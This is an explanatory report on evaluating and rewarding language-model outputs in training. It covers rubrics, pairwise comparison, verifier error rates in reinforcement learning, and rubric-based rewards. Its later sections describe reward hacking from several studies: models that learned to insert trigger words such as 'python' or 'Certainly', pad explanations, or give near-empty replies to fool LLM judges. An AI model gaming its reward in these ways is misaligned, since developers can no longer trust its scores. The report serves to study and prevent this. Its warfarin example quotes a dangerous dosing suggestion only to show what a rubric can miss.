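The best-known argument against relying on rubrics comes from the education researcher D. Royce Sadler. *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* (Sadler, 2009) concerns open-ended student work, where very different pieces can be equally good. Published essay rubrics commonly have 6 to 12 criteria, but Sadler had once collected more than 50 from such rubrics, and the list was still incomplete. Any practical rubric therefore leaves out most of the qualities a grader might reasonably care about, and some works will stand out for one of those missing qualities.

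Sadler proposes that a list of criteria is sufficient only if nobody can find or create an outstanding work that doesn't excel on every criterion, or a work that is strong on every criterion but isn't good.

A rubric could easily miss both dangerous advice and useful advice. Suppose a reader asks about taking ibuprofen with warfarin, and the rubric gives one point each for warning about bleeding, suggesting a call to the doctor, offering another treatment for the pain, and using plain language. A reply might do all four and then add that a reader who can't reach the doctor could skip a day's warfarin and take the ibuprofen instead. That advice is dangerous, but the reply still gets 4 out of 4. Another reply might point out that some cold remedies contain ibuprofen and tell the reader to check the label. A doctor would probably be impressed, but the rubric gives no credit for it.

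Sadler thinks adding two more criteria doesn't solve the problem, partly because the next unusual reply will have some other merit or fault. There may also be qualities that experts recognize but can't put into words. The qualities of a work also affect one another. Six criteria form 15 pairs, and a combination such as a confident tone and a wrong dose can matter far more than you would expect from the separate scores. Using more criteria also makes it harder to combine them into a judgment of the whole work.

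Adding up the points is also a problem because strength on one criterion can make up for weakness on any other. Sadler suggests that experts sometimes require a minimum on every criterion instead, or let one exceptional quality outweigh several flaws. A rule that any dangerous recommendation fails a medical reply would catch the advice about skipping warfarin, but only if the grader recognized the danger without help from the list.

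Sadler's evidence comes largely from conversations with university teachers. Many described works that seemed brilliant as a whole but didn't earn top marks on every criterion. Some teachers then adjusted the separate marks until the total matched their overall impression. Panadero and Jonsson's complaint about anecdotes applies here, although Campbell and Bokhove mention a 2011 study that also found assessors judging the whole first and turning to the criteria afterwards. One good counterexample is still enough to show that a list is incomplete, but Sadler's anecdotes can't show how often this matters or whether grading without a list would do better.

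Grading by overall impression might well do worse than grading with a rubric. Sadler acknowledges that graders who rely on overall impressions get tired, become stricter or more lenient as they go, and react to the quality of the previous essay, though he adds that they probably do some of this with a rubric too. Rezaei and Lovorn cite an experiment in which 100 teachers graded the same essay without a rubric and gave it scores from 60 to the upper 90s.

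An incomplete rubric can measure quality better than unaided impressions if graders apply it consistently enough. The 1961 readers had no list of criteria, and a single reader's grades had a reliability of .31. Even if the readers' consensus captured quality perfectly, one reader's grades would correlate only √.31, or .56, with it. If a rubric covered 80% of the variation in quality, the missing 20% were unrelated to the rest, and graders using the rubric had a reliability of .60, their scores would correlate √(.80 × .60), or .69, with quality. With the other assumptions unchanged, a grader using the rubric would do better than an unaided reader as long as the rubric covered more than about 52% of the variation.

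The figures for the rubric are invented, but they show why Campbell and Bokhove can recommend rubrics while accepting that they are imperfect. Sadler himself mentions research in which simple formulas predicted outcomes at least as well as experts, and sometimes worked nearly as well with equal or even random weights. He objects that those formulas predicted something researchers could later check, such as a medical result, while a grade has no such outcome. That is true, but it also means nobody can show that an expert's overall impression is closer to the true quality than a rubric score.

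Sadler still sees a role for criteria. *Problems with grading rubrics for complex assignments*, a university teacher's summary of a related chapter, quotes him as saying that grading purely by global judgment is as inappropriate as grading purely by rules, and that experienced assessors alternate between the two.

The calculation also assumes that the 80% coverage stays the same once people know the criteria. As with e-rater's features, training makes this unlikely, because it doesn't reward a model for keeping qualities that the criteria leave out.

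### Choosing the better of two

Comparative judgment doesn't require a complete list of criteria. A judge who only has to pick the better reply can take the warning about cold remedies into account, even though nobody thought of it beforehand.

The psychologist Louis Thurstone worked out in 1927 how to turn such choices into a scale. He assumed that a person's impression of the same thing varies a little from one occasion to another. If two essays are almost equally good, the weaker one will sometimes make the better impression and win. If they are far apart, it almost never will. The share of comparisons that an essay wins therefore indicates how far it is above or below the other. If the impressions of essays A and B vary independently around averages a and b, each with a standard deviation of s, then

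P(A beats B) = Φ((a − b) / (s√2))

Here Φ gives the proportion of a normal curve that lies below a given value. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a simpler formula in 1952, which gives similar results and is now more common:

P(A beats B) = w_A / (w_A + w_B)

Each w is the strength of an essay. If A has twice the strength of B, A should win two comparisons out of three. Taking the logarithm of the odds gives log(odds that A wins) = θ_A − θ_B, where θ is the logarithm of w. The Rasch equation subtracts a grader's severity from the quality of each work, so severity cancels in this difference.

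To see how the calculation works, suppose that doctors compare three replies to the warfarin question, with 15 comparisons for each pair.

| Pair | Result | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A wins 10, B wins 5 | 2 to 1 |
| B and C | B wins 10, C wins 5 | 2 to 1 |
| A and C | A wins 12, C wins 3 | 4 to 1 |

A has 22 wins in total, B has 15 and C has 8. A computer can estimate the strengths by starting with a guess and repeatedly updating it:

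new strength = total wins / sum over opponents of (comparisons / (own strength + opponent's strength))

If every strength starts at 1, the first round gives 1.47 for A, 1.00 for B and 0.53 for C. Further rounds settle at a ratio of 4 to 2 to 1, which another update leaves unchanged. A's new strength, for example, is 22 / (15/6 + 15/5), which is 4 again. The doctors could have skipped comparing A with C, because A's odds of 2 to 1 against B and B's odds of 2 to 1 against C already imply odds of 4 to 1. This makes the method practical for large sets of work, where judges can compare only a small fraction of the pairs.

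The formula assumes that all the works lie on a single scale. Suppose one third of the doctors rank the replies A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. Every reply wins half of its comparisons, so the formula gives all three the same strength, although the doctors had clear preferences in every pair. Like an average score, the result doesn't show that the judges had different standards.

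### Why the reported reliabilities are too high

Comparative judgment has produced some very high reliabilities. *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order* (Whitehouse and Pollitt, 2012) reports a reliability of .97 for 564 geography essays compared by 23 teachers and examiners. That figure describes a final ranking that combines many judgments, so it isn't comparable to the reliability of one person's marks. If 22 markers each marked every essay and their scores correlated .60 with one another, their combined scores would also reach .97 by the Spearman-Brown formula.

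The way essays were paired also raised the reliability figure. There are 158,766 possible pairs of 564 essays, and comparing most of them adds little information because the better essay is obvious. Adaptive software therefore uses the results so far to pair essays that seem close in quality. In 2015 Tom Bramley of Cambridge Assessment, an exam research organization, found that this adaptive pairing inflates the reliability. *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*, an article sympathetic to the method, accepts that the adaptive part of the algorithm had a problem.

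To see how this can happen, suppose, as an extreme case, that the judges toss a coin, and an essay wins three of its first four comparisons with average essays. Its odds are 3 to 1, so its estimated θ is log 3, or 1.10, where an average essay has 0. It then wins four of its next eight comparisons. If those eight opponents are also average, its record is 7 wins out of 12, and the estimate drops to log(7/5), or 0.34, which removes most of the effect of the early luck. But adaptive software would choose opponents that also seem to have a θ of about 1.10. The formula predicts that an essay at 1.10 will win half of its comparisons with them, so the estimate stays there.

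The opponents may also have been lucky. Early winners keep being paired with each other, as do early losers, so differences that arose by chance persist. The usual reliability coefficient compares the spread of the estimates with their margins of error, and it counts this leftover spread as real differences in quality.

Whitehouse and Pollitt used adaptive pairing, so their .97 is probably too high, though the figure alone doesn't show by how much. *The reliability of adaptive comparative judgment*, a summary from Cambridge Assessment, calls for reporting reliability in ways that avoid this bias. A simple check is to have two separate groups of judges rank the same work and see how closely their rankings match.

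### What a ranking leaves out

A ranking can't show whether any of the work is good enough. The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the ratios between strengths, so three excellent replies and three dangerous ones could have the same strengths of 4, 2 and 1. Examiners therefore include some works whose grades they already know, much as Sunkavalli used anchor essays to correct model graders.

The missing standard can help in training. If each reply's reward is its θ, GRPO gives A an advantage of +1.22, B zero and C −1.22, however good or bad the three are. If the replies were graded against a pass mark and all three missed it, the model would learn nothing, but from a ranking it can still learn to write the least dangerous of three bad replies. The missing standard does harm when the replies are equally good, because a judge who has to pick a winner will decide by chance or by a trivial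 feature such as length, and GRPO will reinforce the winner as though it were better.

A comparison also doesn't show why one piece of work beat another. A student who learns that an essay came 212th out of 564 doesn't know what to improve. A developer can only guess from a record of wins and losses what the judges were responding to, whereas an analytic rubric shows that a reply got its points for, say, plain language, and the developer can then check whether it deserved them. Without set criteria, judges can reward merits nobody foresaw, but they can also reward padding. Judges can explain their choices afterwards, but their explanations may not give the real reasons.

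### Model graders as judges

No More Marking, a British company that runs comparative judgment for schools, has used AI judges alongside teachers for about a year. Its director of education and its chief executive describe the results in *The black box of AI assessment* (Christodoulou and Wheadon, April 2026). On children's creative writing, two people pick the same winner about 85% of the time, and an AI judge and a person agree 82% to 83% of the time.

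If each pair has one right answer and judges err independently, two people who agree 85% of the time are each wrong about 8% of the time, and an AI judge that agrees with them 82.5% of the time is wrong about 11% of the time. That error rate would be good enough for many purposes if the errors were random. But 16 replies from the same model vary less than children's writing does, so the figures don't carry over to training.

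Christodoulou and Wheadon also report that the AI judges' results show children's writing improving quickly at first and then more slowly, as earlier research would predict. They found similar correlations between children's results in successive sessions when some schools used AI judges and others used people. Most of the large disagreements between AI and human judges came from human errors, such as pressing the wrong button or being misled by bad handwriting. The company sells the system but also publishes a list of open problems, including unusual pieces of writing that the AI still handles badly.

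Christodoulou has tried to think of ways to get an undeserved top mark from the AI judges and hasn't found one that would work. This is weak evidence that the judges can't be fooled, because it is a thought experiment, whereas the people who fooled e-rater in 2001 wrote essays and had them scored. The company lists adversarial testing as something still to do. Its main protection, which has no equivalent in most training runs, is that people make 10% of the judgments, so two people see every piece of writing.

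It isn't settled whether a language model grades better by scoring answers one at a time or by comparing them. *Aligning with Human Judgement* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) found that rankings built from a model's comparisons matched human judgments better than its direct scores did. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues, 2025) tested adding features to weaker answers that tend to raise the model's grade without improving the answer. The model's preferences flipped in about 35% of cases when it compared two answers, and in 9% when it scored them separately. Both experiments used models that are now old, so the percentages may well be different for newer ones.

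The two findings are compatible. A grader that compares two answers directly can detect small differences in quality or decoration that would disappear in a score from 1 to 10. Comparison may therefore be better for ranking answers that nobody wrote to please the grader, but riskier for training. Separate scores would lose some of their advantage in GRPO, however, because dividing by the group's standard deviation also magnifies small differences in scores.

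Comparisons also require more calls to the grader. Scoring 16 replies takes 16 calls, while comparing every pair takes 120, or 240 if the grader sees each pair in both orders. At 120 comparisons per question, a training run as large as R1-Zero's would need about 40 million. A developer could instead compare each reply with one fixed reference reply, which takes only 16 calls. But if the model improves until nearly all its replies beat the reference, those comparisons no longer show which reply is best.

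## Programmatic checks and the errors they make

Rubrics and comparisons rely on a judge to evaluate answers. In reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR), someone decides in advance what counts as correct, and a program applies that standard to every answer the same way. The reward is verifiable, but it can still be wrong because the answer key is wrong, the program misreads an answer, or an answer passes without doing what the developer wanted.

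Developers have widely assumed that rewards computed by a program are hard to game. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, says that because a program computes the reward, "there is no reward hacking against a flawed reward model". Its one exception is answers that pass the check without being correct. The range of answers that can do this depends on the kind of check.

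### What each kind of check certifies

An answer-matching program extracts the final answer from a response, converts it to a standard form and compares it with the key. Its usual mistake is to reject a right answer written in an unexpected way, as *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found on several mathematics datasets. Gupta and Joshi report that at least 99% of the mathematics answers these programs accept are right, but that the programs accept only 86% to 93% of the right answers. On general science questions, the programs accept 35% to 58% of the right answers. The rate also depends on a program's settings. Four configurations of widely used checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of answers, which were all mathematically equivalent rewrites of the key.

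Checking the final answer doesn't test the reasoning behind it. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) studied this with a task in which a set of rules allows or blocks an AI agent's action, and a language model has to explain the decision by naming the features of the case that determined it. The researchers could run the rules on all 124,416 possible cases, so they knew exactly which features mattered. A check on the decision alone was no better than chance at picking the more faithful of two explanations. It was also nearly useless for training, because the model almost always got the decision right, so the rewards gave it nothing to learn from in 137 of 150 steps.

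A unit test runs a program on one input and compares the output with the expected one. Passing a set of tests shows only that the program works on those inputs. If every test of a sorting program uses a list without repeated numbers, a program that deletes repeats will pass. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that gave HumanEval, a programming benchmark, 80 times as many tests, which lowered models' measured pass rates by up to 28.9%. In another study, an automated attacker looked for incorrect repairs to real software that would still pass the tests, and found one for 28.5% of the sampled tasks. Stricter tests can also reject correct programs. When researchers inspected programs that passed a benchmark's original tests but failed an extended set, only about half were wrong.

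Formal proof checking is the strictest of these methods. A proof checker such as Lean verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language, so a proof that passes does prove the theorem as stated. But someone has to translate the original problem into that language, and Lean can't detect a bad translation. If an error limits the theorem to whole numbers that are both greater than 5 and less than 3, for example, any claim about them can be proved, because no such numbers exist. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of five Lean benchmarks that listed 4,833 findings and confirmed 398 of them mechanically. The findings included statements that assert nothing and others that can't be proved.

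### How errors weaken the signal

Let a be the false-positive rate, the share of wrong answers that the checker accepts, and b the false-negative rate, the share of right answers that it rejects. Suppose that the errors depend on nothing except whether the answer is right. A right answer then earns a reward of 1 with probability 1 − b, and a wrong one earns it with probability a. The difference between their expected rewards is

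J = (1 − b) − a = 1 − a − b

A perfect checker has a J of 1 and a coin toss has a J of 0. If J is negative, wrong answers earn the reward more often than right ones. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that the average advantage is then J/σ higher for right answers than for wrong ones. In that analysis, accuracy rises when J is positive, drifts when it is zero and falls when it is negative.

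The table applies this to two checkers tested on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The last column is for a large group of answers, a quarter of which are right.

| Checker | Wrong answers accepted (a) | Right answers rejected (b) | J | Gap in advantage (J/σ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect checker | 0% | 0% | 1 | 2.31 |
| Rule-based program | 0% | 10.4% | .896 | 2.15 |
| Language model | 33.6% | 16.2% | .502 | 1.01 |

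In this example the rule-based program keeps 93% of the perfect checker's signal, and the language model keeps 44%. The figures come from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which, like Gupta and Joshi, models the two kinds of error with separate rates. The formula requires a to be a share of wrong answers and b a share of right ones, as Gupta and Joshi define them, so some published error figures don't fit. For example, Gupta and Joshi report from *TinyV* (2025) that 38.5% of the answers a rule-based checker had rejected were correct, but this can't serve as b because it is a share of rejected answers.

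### Random errors mostly slow learning

In the analysis by Rad and colleagues, a small positive J slows training but doesn't change where it ends. Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, tested an extreme case by training Qwen-2.5-7B on mathematics problems with the rewards reversed on a random 40% of questions, so that wrong answers earned the point and right ones didn't. The rewards were correct on the other 60%, so J was 60% minus 40%, or 20%. Accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with 75.85% when all rewards were correct. When the rewards were reversed on half the questions, which makes J zero, training failed.

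*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) derives the same factor for false positives and false negatives that each affect a whole group of answers. The advantages stay the same with probability (1 − a)(1 − b), reverse with probability ab, and otherwise become zero. On average, they are multiplied by (1 − a)(1 − b) − ab, which equals 1 − a − b.

J doesn't fully predict how random errors affect training. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 30% of the questions, even though J was .4. On programming tasks with a J of .3, a model trained by Rad and colleagues reached 16.0% accuracy when most of the errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, compared with 20.8% with clean rewards. More computation may not recover the lost accuracy. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* reports that two small Qwen models stayed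 less accurate under random errors even when they wrote many more answers per question. Gupta and Joshi attribute part of such lasting losses to fixed training budgets and to the penalty that keeps a model close to its starting version.

Lv and colleagues also ran an experiment on open-ended requests, using reward models with accuracies of 85%, 75% and 65%. Training with the 85% model gave a net win rate only four points higher than training with the 75% model, but training with the 65% model led to clearly worse responses. This suggests that a moderately inaccurate grader can be good enough for a while, but the runs lasted only 200 steps, which may be too short for a model to learn to exploit the grader's errors.

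### Why random rewards can appear to work

A follow-up by Lv and colleagues helps explain why so many wrong rewards did so little harm. They rewarded the same Qwen model for using phrases such as "First I need to", without checking its answers. Its accuracy peaked at 70.21%, then declined because the model kept reconsidering problems it had already solved until it ran out of space. Qwen must have had most of the necessary ability before this training. So the result with rewards reversed on 40% of questions is good evidence that noisy rewards can bring out an existing ability, but weak evidence that they can teach a new one.

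Even rewards assigned at random can raise a model's score. In a study that Gupta and Joshi summarize, random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse, and Qwen's gains largely disappeared on a 2025 competition.

Researchers disagree about the cause. One explanation is that training strengthens Qwen's useful habit of writing code while reasoning. Its accuracy rises as it writes code more often. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* reports that random and other uninformative rewards raised the share of answers containing code from about 65% to over 90%. Clipping, which limits how far one update can change an answer's probability, may spread the habit because it can favour whatever the model already tends to write.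 *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes this. According to Gupta and Joshi, the paper calculates that clipping has too small an effect and reports gains in strong models from other families.

Another explanation is that the model had seen the test. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest for 54.6% of the problems and Llama-3.1-8B for 3.8%. On problems that Qwen could not have seen, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found a small improvement on a newer benchmark. The model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, so it may only have learned to format its answers better.

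These explanations can all be partly true. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) argues that random rewards help when the starting model can already produce the useful behaviour and the prompt elicits it. In that case, a higher score after training is poor evidence that the grader was accurate. Gupta and Joshi recommend training a copy of the model with random rewards for comparison.

This problem affects much of the research on checker errors. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model. Most tasks were mathematical, and few of the models had more than 32 billion parameters. Similar effects may occur in larger models or in open-ended work, but their size there is unknown.

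### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence for Gupta and Joshi's distinction between random and exploitable errors in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, which tests both kinds on the same task. In each run, they trained a small Qwen model to add and subtract decimal numbers, using a checker with a different fault. The model's accuracy before training was 20.6%.

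| Fault in the checker | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| None | 85.6% |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% |
| Accepts any answer within 10% of the right one | 69.2% |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3% |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6% |

When the rewarded word was "python", the model learned to write something like Python code, followed by an invented output. A response with code always earned the reward, while an ordinary solution earned it only if it got the sum right, which at first happened about one time in five. When the word was "Certainly", the model put it in front of mostly correct working. Once every response included the word, all the rewards were equal, which left no incentive to improve.

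J doesn't predict this collapse. The checker with the "python" fault never rejected a right answer, so b was zero and J was 1 − a, which can't be negative. The analysis of random errors therefore implies that the model should have improved or, at worst, stayed the same. But that analysis assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to be accepted, and here the model could raise a wrong answer's chance to 100% by writing one word.

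Egashira and colleagues found that the damage depends on how common the triggering behaviour is before training, and on whether responses containing it tend to be right. They repeated the experiment with three-word phrases as triggers. "Reason step by" and "let me verify" were about equally associated with wrong answers, but "reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of responses and "let me verify" in 5.9%. Rewarding "reason step by" led the model to repeat its instructions endlessly, and accuracy fell to 2%. With "let me verify", the model learned to do the sums correctly without using the phrase, and reached 89% accuracy. Another model never wrote "python" during training, so the fault triggered by that word did it no harm.

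A mistake also spreads more easily if the checker rewards it on many questions. In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems, with a checker that accepted one wrong answer to each. After training, an average of 2.5% of rewarded answers were wrong when every problem had a different accepted wrong answer, compared with 16.0% when all 64 shared the same one. The checker's false-positive rate was the same in both cases.

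The difference arises because a model uses the same parameters for every question. If a wrong answer earns a reward on one problem and fails on 63 others, the failures make the model less likely to give that answer on any of them. The ten runs with a shared wrong answer ended anywhere from 2% to 56%, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but its direction was the same at every learning rate that kept training stable. This may be why, in one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, weak unit tests inflated the training reward but didn't change accuracy on new problems. Each set of weak tests accepts different wrong programs, whereas the answer "python" earned a reward on every sum.

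Language models used as checkers can have triggers that work on almost any task, even when the checker has the correct answer to compare with. In *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), responses consisting only of punctuation, such as a colon, passed up to 35% of the time with GPT-4o as the checker. Gupta and Joshi report average pass rates for several such near-empty responses of 14.6% with GPT-4o, 6.0% with OpenAI's o1 and 80.6% with Llama-3-70B. These models are now old, and newer ones may be harder to fool. But a model in training can find such a trigger on its own. In one run, 94.26% of the responses turned into the words "Thought Process:". In another experiment, five of ten runs collapsed, mostly to empty responses.

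### Which way a checker errs

Verifiable rewards are very hard to game when the checking program accepts no wrong answers, like the rule-based checker on MATH-500, but they can still reward a model for skipping the reasoning. *Reward Hacking Mitigation using Verifiable Composite Rewards* (2025) describes models that learned to reveal the answer to a medical question early, without reasoning it through. The answers were right, so checking them against an answer key couldn't have exposed the problem.

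Models can learn to exploit programs that check something easier than correctness. Arunkumar and colleagues trained a model with a program that checked whether the features the model named were enough to determine the decision, but didn't penalize unnecessary ones. The model learned to name more features than it needed, in one case eight where three would have done. Its score from the program reached .940 while the true quality of its explanations fell from .731 to .667. Padding also raised scores from e-rater, another grader that isn't a language model. Gupta and Joshi describe a logic benchmark on which models had to find a general rule but could pass by listing the answer for each example, which one model did on up to 74% of the hard tasks. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) found that models optimized against checkers for mathematics, code and structured commands earned high rewards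 for wrong answers because of ordinary programming mistakes in the checkers.

Rule-based answer matching mostly errs by rejecting right answers, while language models mostly err by accepting wrong ones, including when they grade against a rubric. There are exceptions. One reward model for mathematics accepted 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. When language models wrote new tests for faulty programming tasks, 61.9% of those tests rejected the reference solution.

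A model can often get around a false negative by changing the form of its answer. Egashira and colleagues tested a checker that rejected every answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and its arithmetic then improved much as it had with a perfect checker, only later. The switch to Chinese would inconvenience a developer, but the model could still add. A false positive, by contrast, rewards a wrong answer, and if the model can trigger it at will, the reward no longer depends on adding correctly.

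A developer who extends programmatic checks to open-ended work can therefore lose their main advantage. A program that awarded a point whenever a reply to the reader on warfarin mentioned "bleeding" would be inexpensive to run and perfectly consistent, but any reply could earn the point just by including that word. A language model grader that sometimes rejected good replies for unusual phrasing, but never passed a dangerous one, would make more mistakes on ordinary replies but be safer to train on.

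## Using rubrics as rewards for training

Like a programmatic check, a rubric reward has the advantage of a standard fixed in advance, but a language model judges whether the work meets it. The best-known version is *Rubrics as Rewards*, which Gunjal and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026.

### From a reference answer to a reward

Gunjal and colleagues start with a question and a reference answer. A strong model (GPT-4o for medicine, o3-mini for science) uses both to write 7 to 20 criteria, with an average of only 7.5. It labels each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall (a mistake to avoid). The model being trained is given only the question and writes 16 answers. A cheaper model, GPT-4o-mini, grades the answers against the criteria, and GRPO converts the grades into advantages.

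One of the medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a full correction of 780 milliequivalents, then recommends about 150 as a safer start. The rubric gives credit for the formula, the recommendation of 150, the calculation steps and the reason for giving only part of the dose. These criteria follow the reference answer closely, so a doctor who reached a safe dose by a different method would lose points.

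If the grader judges each criterion separately, the reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets:

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here k is the number of criteria, wⱼ is the weight of criterion j, and cⱼ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it doesn't. Gunjal and colleagues set the weights at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls.

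A rubric for the reader on warfarin might have one criterion of each kind. The reply should name the bleeding risk (1.0), offer an alternative painkiller (0.7), advise asking a clinician (0.3) and avoid telling the reader to stop taking warfarin (0.9). The weights add up to 2.9.

| Reply | Points | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Meets all four criteria | 2.9 | 1.00 |
| Omits only the clinician | 2.6 | .90 |
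| Omits only the alternative | 2.2 | .76 |
| Tells the reader to stop warfarin but meets the other three | 2.0 | .69 |
| Omits only the bleeding risk | 1.9 | .66 |
| Is blank | 0.9 | .31 |

The reply that tells the reader to stop warfarin, which could let a dangerous clot form, scores higher than the one that only omits the bleeding risk. To ensure that no reply with this mistake outscores one that avoids it, the developer would have to weight the pitfall above 2.0, the total of the other three weights.

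The blank reply gets .31 for avoiding a mistake, but this does little harm in GRPO, which only compares replies to the same question. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes an open-source grading tool that subtracts points for pitfalls and divides the total by the positive points alone. On that scale, the blank reply gets 0 and the reply that tells the reader to stop warfarin gets .55. The second scale is a shifted and stretched copy of the first, so both produce the same advantages unless a reply's penalties exceed its credits. Autorubric raises negative totals to zero, so a reply that recommends a clinician, tells the reader to stop warfarin and does nothing else gets the same 0 as a blank one.

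The wording of a pitfall item determines whether a positive weight rewards avoiding a mistake or making it. Gunjal and colleagues say they phrase pitfalls so that avoiding the mistake earns the points. But they prompt the rubric writer to describe the mistake itself, beginning with "Recommends" or "Does not mention", and to give the item a negative weight. A developer who reused these items with positive weights would have to reword them first. Otherwise, the model being trained would earn 0.9 points for making the mistake.

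### One sum or one overall score

Gunjal and colleagues call the weighted sum explicit aggregation. In their other method, implicit aggregation, the grader reads the whole rubric with its labels and gives the answer one score from 1 to 10, which the software rescales to between 0 and 1. With 16 answers and 7.5 criteria, judging each criterion separately would take about 120 grader calls per question, the same number as comparing every pair of answers, while implicit aggregation takes 16.

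An overall score lets the grader consider combinations, such as a confident tone with a wrong dose, which Sadler thought a sum would miss. But the halo effect can influence the score, and the developer can't see which criteria the answer met. Using an overall score, called implicit aggregation, gave the best results overall. Gunjal and colleagues describe fixed weighted sums as easier to interpret but sometimes brittle, and leave the choice to the developer.

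RLVR is the case where k is 1, the weight is 1, and the only criterion is whether a checker finds that the answer matches the key. The formula then gives 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. A developer can also include a checker's verdict as one criterion in a longer rubric. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* cites work on mathematics that adds criteria against spurious reasoning steps, which a check of the final answer would miss.

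A checker and a model grader use the same formula but make different errors. If the false-positive rate is a and the false-negative rate is b, meeting a criterion with weight w raises the expected total by w × (1 − a − b) points instead of w. These rates differ between criteria, so the grader's errors change the relative weights. Suppose the warning about bleeding has a weight of 1, and the grader sees one in 30% of the replies that lack it and misses 10% of real warnings. That criterion is then worth 0.6 points. The alternative painkiller, with a nominal weight of 0.7 and error rates of 2% and 3%, is worth 0.67, so it counts for more than the warning even though it was meant to count for less.

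### Results in medicine and science

Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, for 300 steps on about 20,000 questions in each field. They compared rubric rewards with two baselines in which the grader gave an overall score from 1 to 10 without a rubric, one with the reference answer and one without it. Rubric rewards produced relative gains over the baseline without the reference answer of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

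The gains over the grader that saw the reference answer were small. A second experiment, with about 3,500 HealthBench conversations for training and 1,000 others for testing, gives a clearer comparison. All three rubric rewards in the table use implicit aggregation.

| Training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Overall score, no reference answer | 23.9% |
| Overall score, reference answer in view | 31.7% |
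| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on a reference answer | 35.9% |

Simply showing the grader a reference answer achieved about two thirds of the total gain. Gunjal and colleagues write that even the weakest rubric method significantly outperformed this simpler one, but the difference is 0.3 points. What appears to be the same setup scored 35.9% in this comparison and 37.2% in another of theirs, so differences of about one point probably mean little. The 4.2-point advantage of a rubric based on a reference answer is more convincing.

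The HealthBench scores don't fully show how much the model improved, because GPT-4o-mini both supplied the training rewards and graded the test. A model that learned to produce what GPT-4o-mini grades highly would score better on HealthBench even if its answers were no better. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is better evidence of real improvement because that test has an answer key, but it only covers questions with a single right answer.

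Some parts of the rubric mattered less than expected. A model trained with the full rubric scored 37.2%, and removing the pitfalls left that score unchanged. The score was 38.8% without the labels that mark importance and 34.9% with only the essential criteria. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that it is hard for a model to write useful pitfalls because it has to anticipate the trained model's mistakes. An average over 1,000 conversations also may not show the benefit of pitfalls, since it would hardly change if the trained model stopped making a rare but dangerous mistake.

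Rubrics also helped weak graders. With Qwen-7B-Instruct as the grader, the trained model scored 26.7% with a rubric and 22.0% without one. With GPT-4o-mini, the scores were 27.9% and 25.3%. With a 14-billion-parameter Qwen grader, the rubric barely raised the score, so the benefit doesn't depend only on the grader's size.

A list of four generic criteria (correct, complete, concise and useful) did poorly as a reward. Such criteria don't include the facts a grader needs for a specific task, such as that a patient needs 150 milliequivalents and not 780. The reward therefore has to use task-specific rubrics, but most teams of doctors couldn't write 20,000 of them.

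### Who writes the criteria

In the table above, the rubrics that o3-mini wrote from reference answers did about as well as the physicians' rubrics. Rubrics written without reference answers led to scores of 34.2% when GPT-4o wrote them and 31.9% when Qwen-7B-Instruct did. Qwen-7B-Instruct is a close relative of the model in training, so the model was nearly writing its own rubrics, and the score was only three points below the one from the physicians' rubrics.

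These small differences don't show that experts are unnecessary. The physicians wrote their criteria to evaluate models, and a skilled rubric writer might produce better ones for training. Model-written rubrics can also be too lenient. *RUBAS* (2026), which trains AI agents to act safely, compared model-written rubrics with a human-revised version on 200 training examples. The human-revised version was generally stricter, mainly because it tightened vague or permissive criteria. Scores under GPT-5.1's rubrics differed from those under the human-revised version by 0.115 on average. Scores under five sets of GPT-5.1 rubrics differed from one another by about as much (0.120). But regenerating a rubric can raise or lower scores, while the models' leniency mostly raises them.

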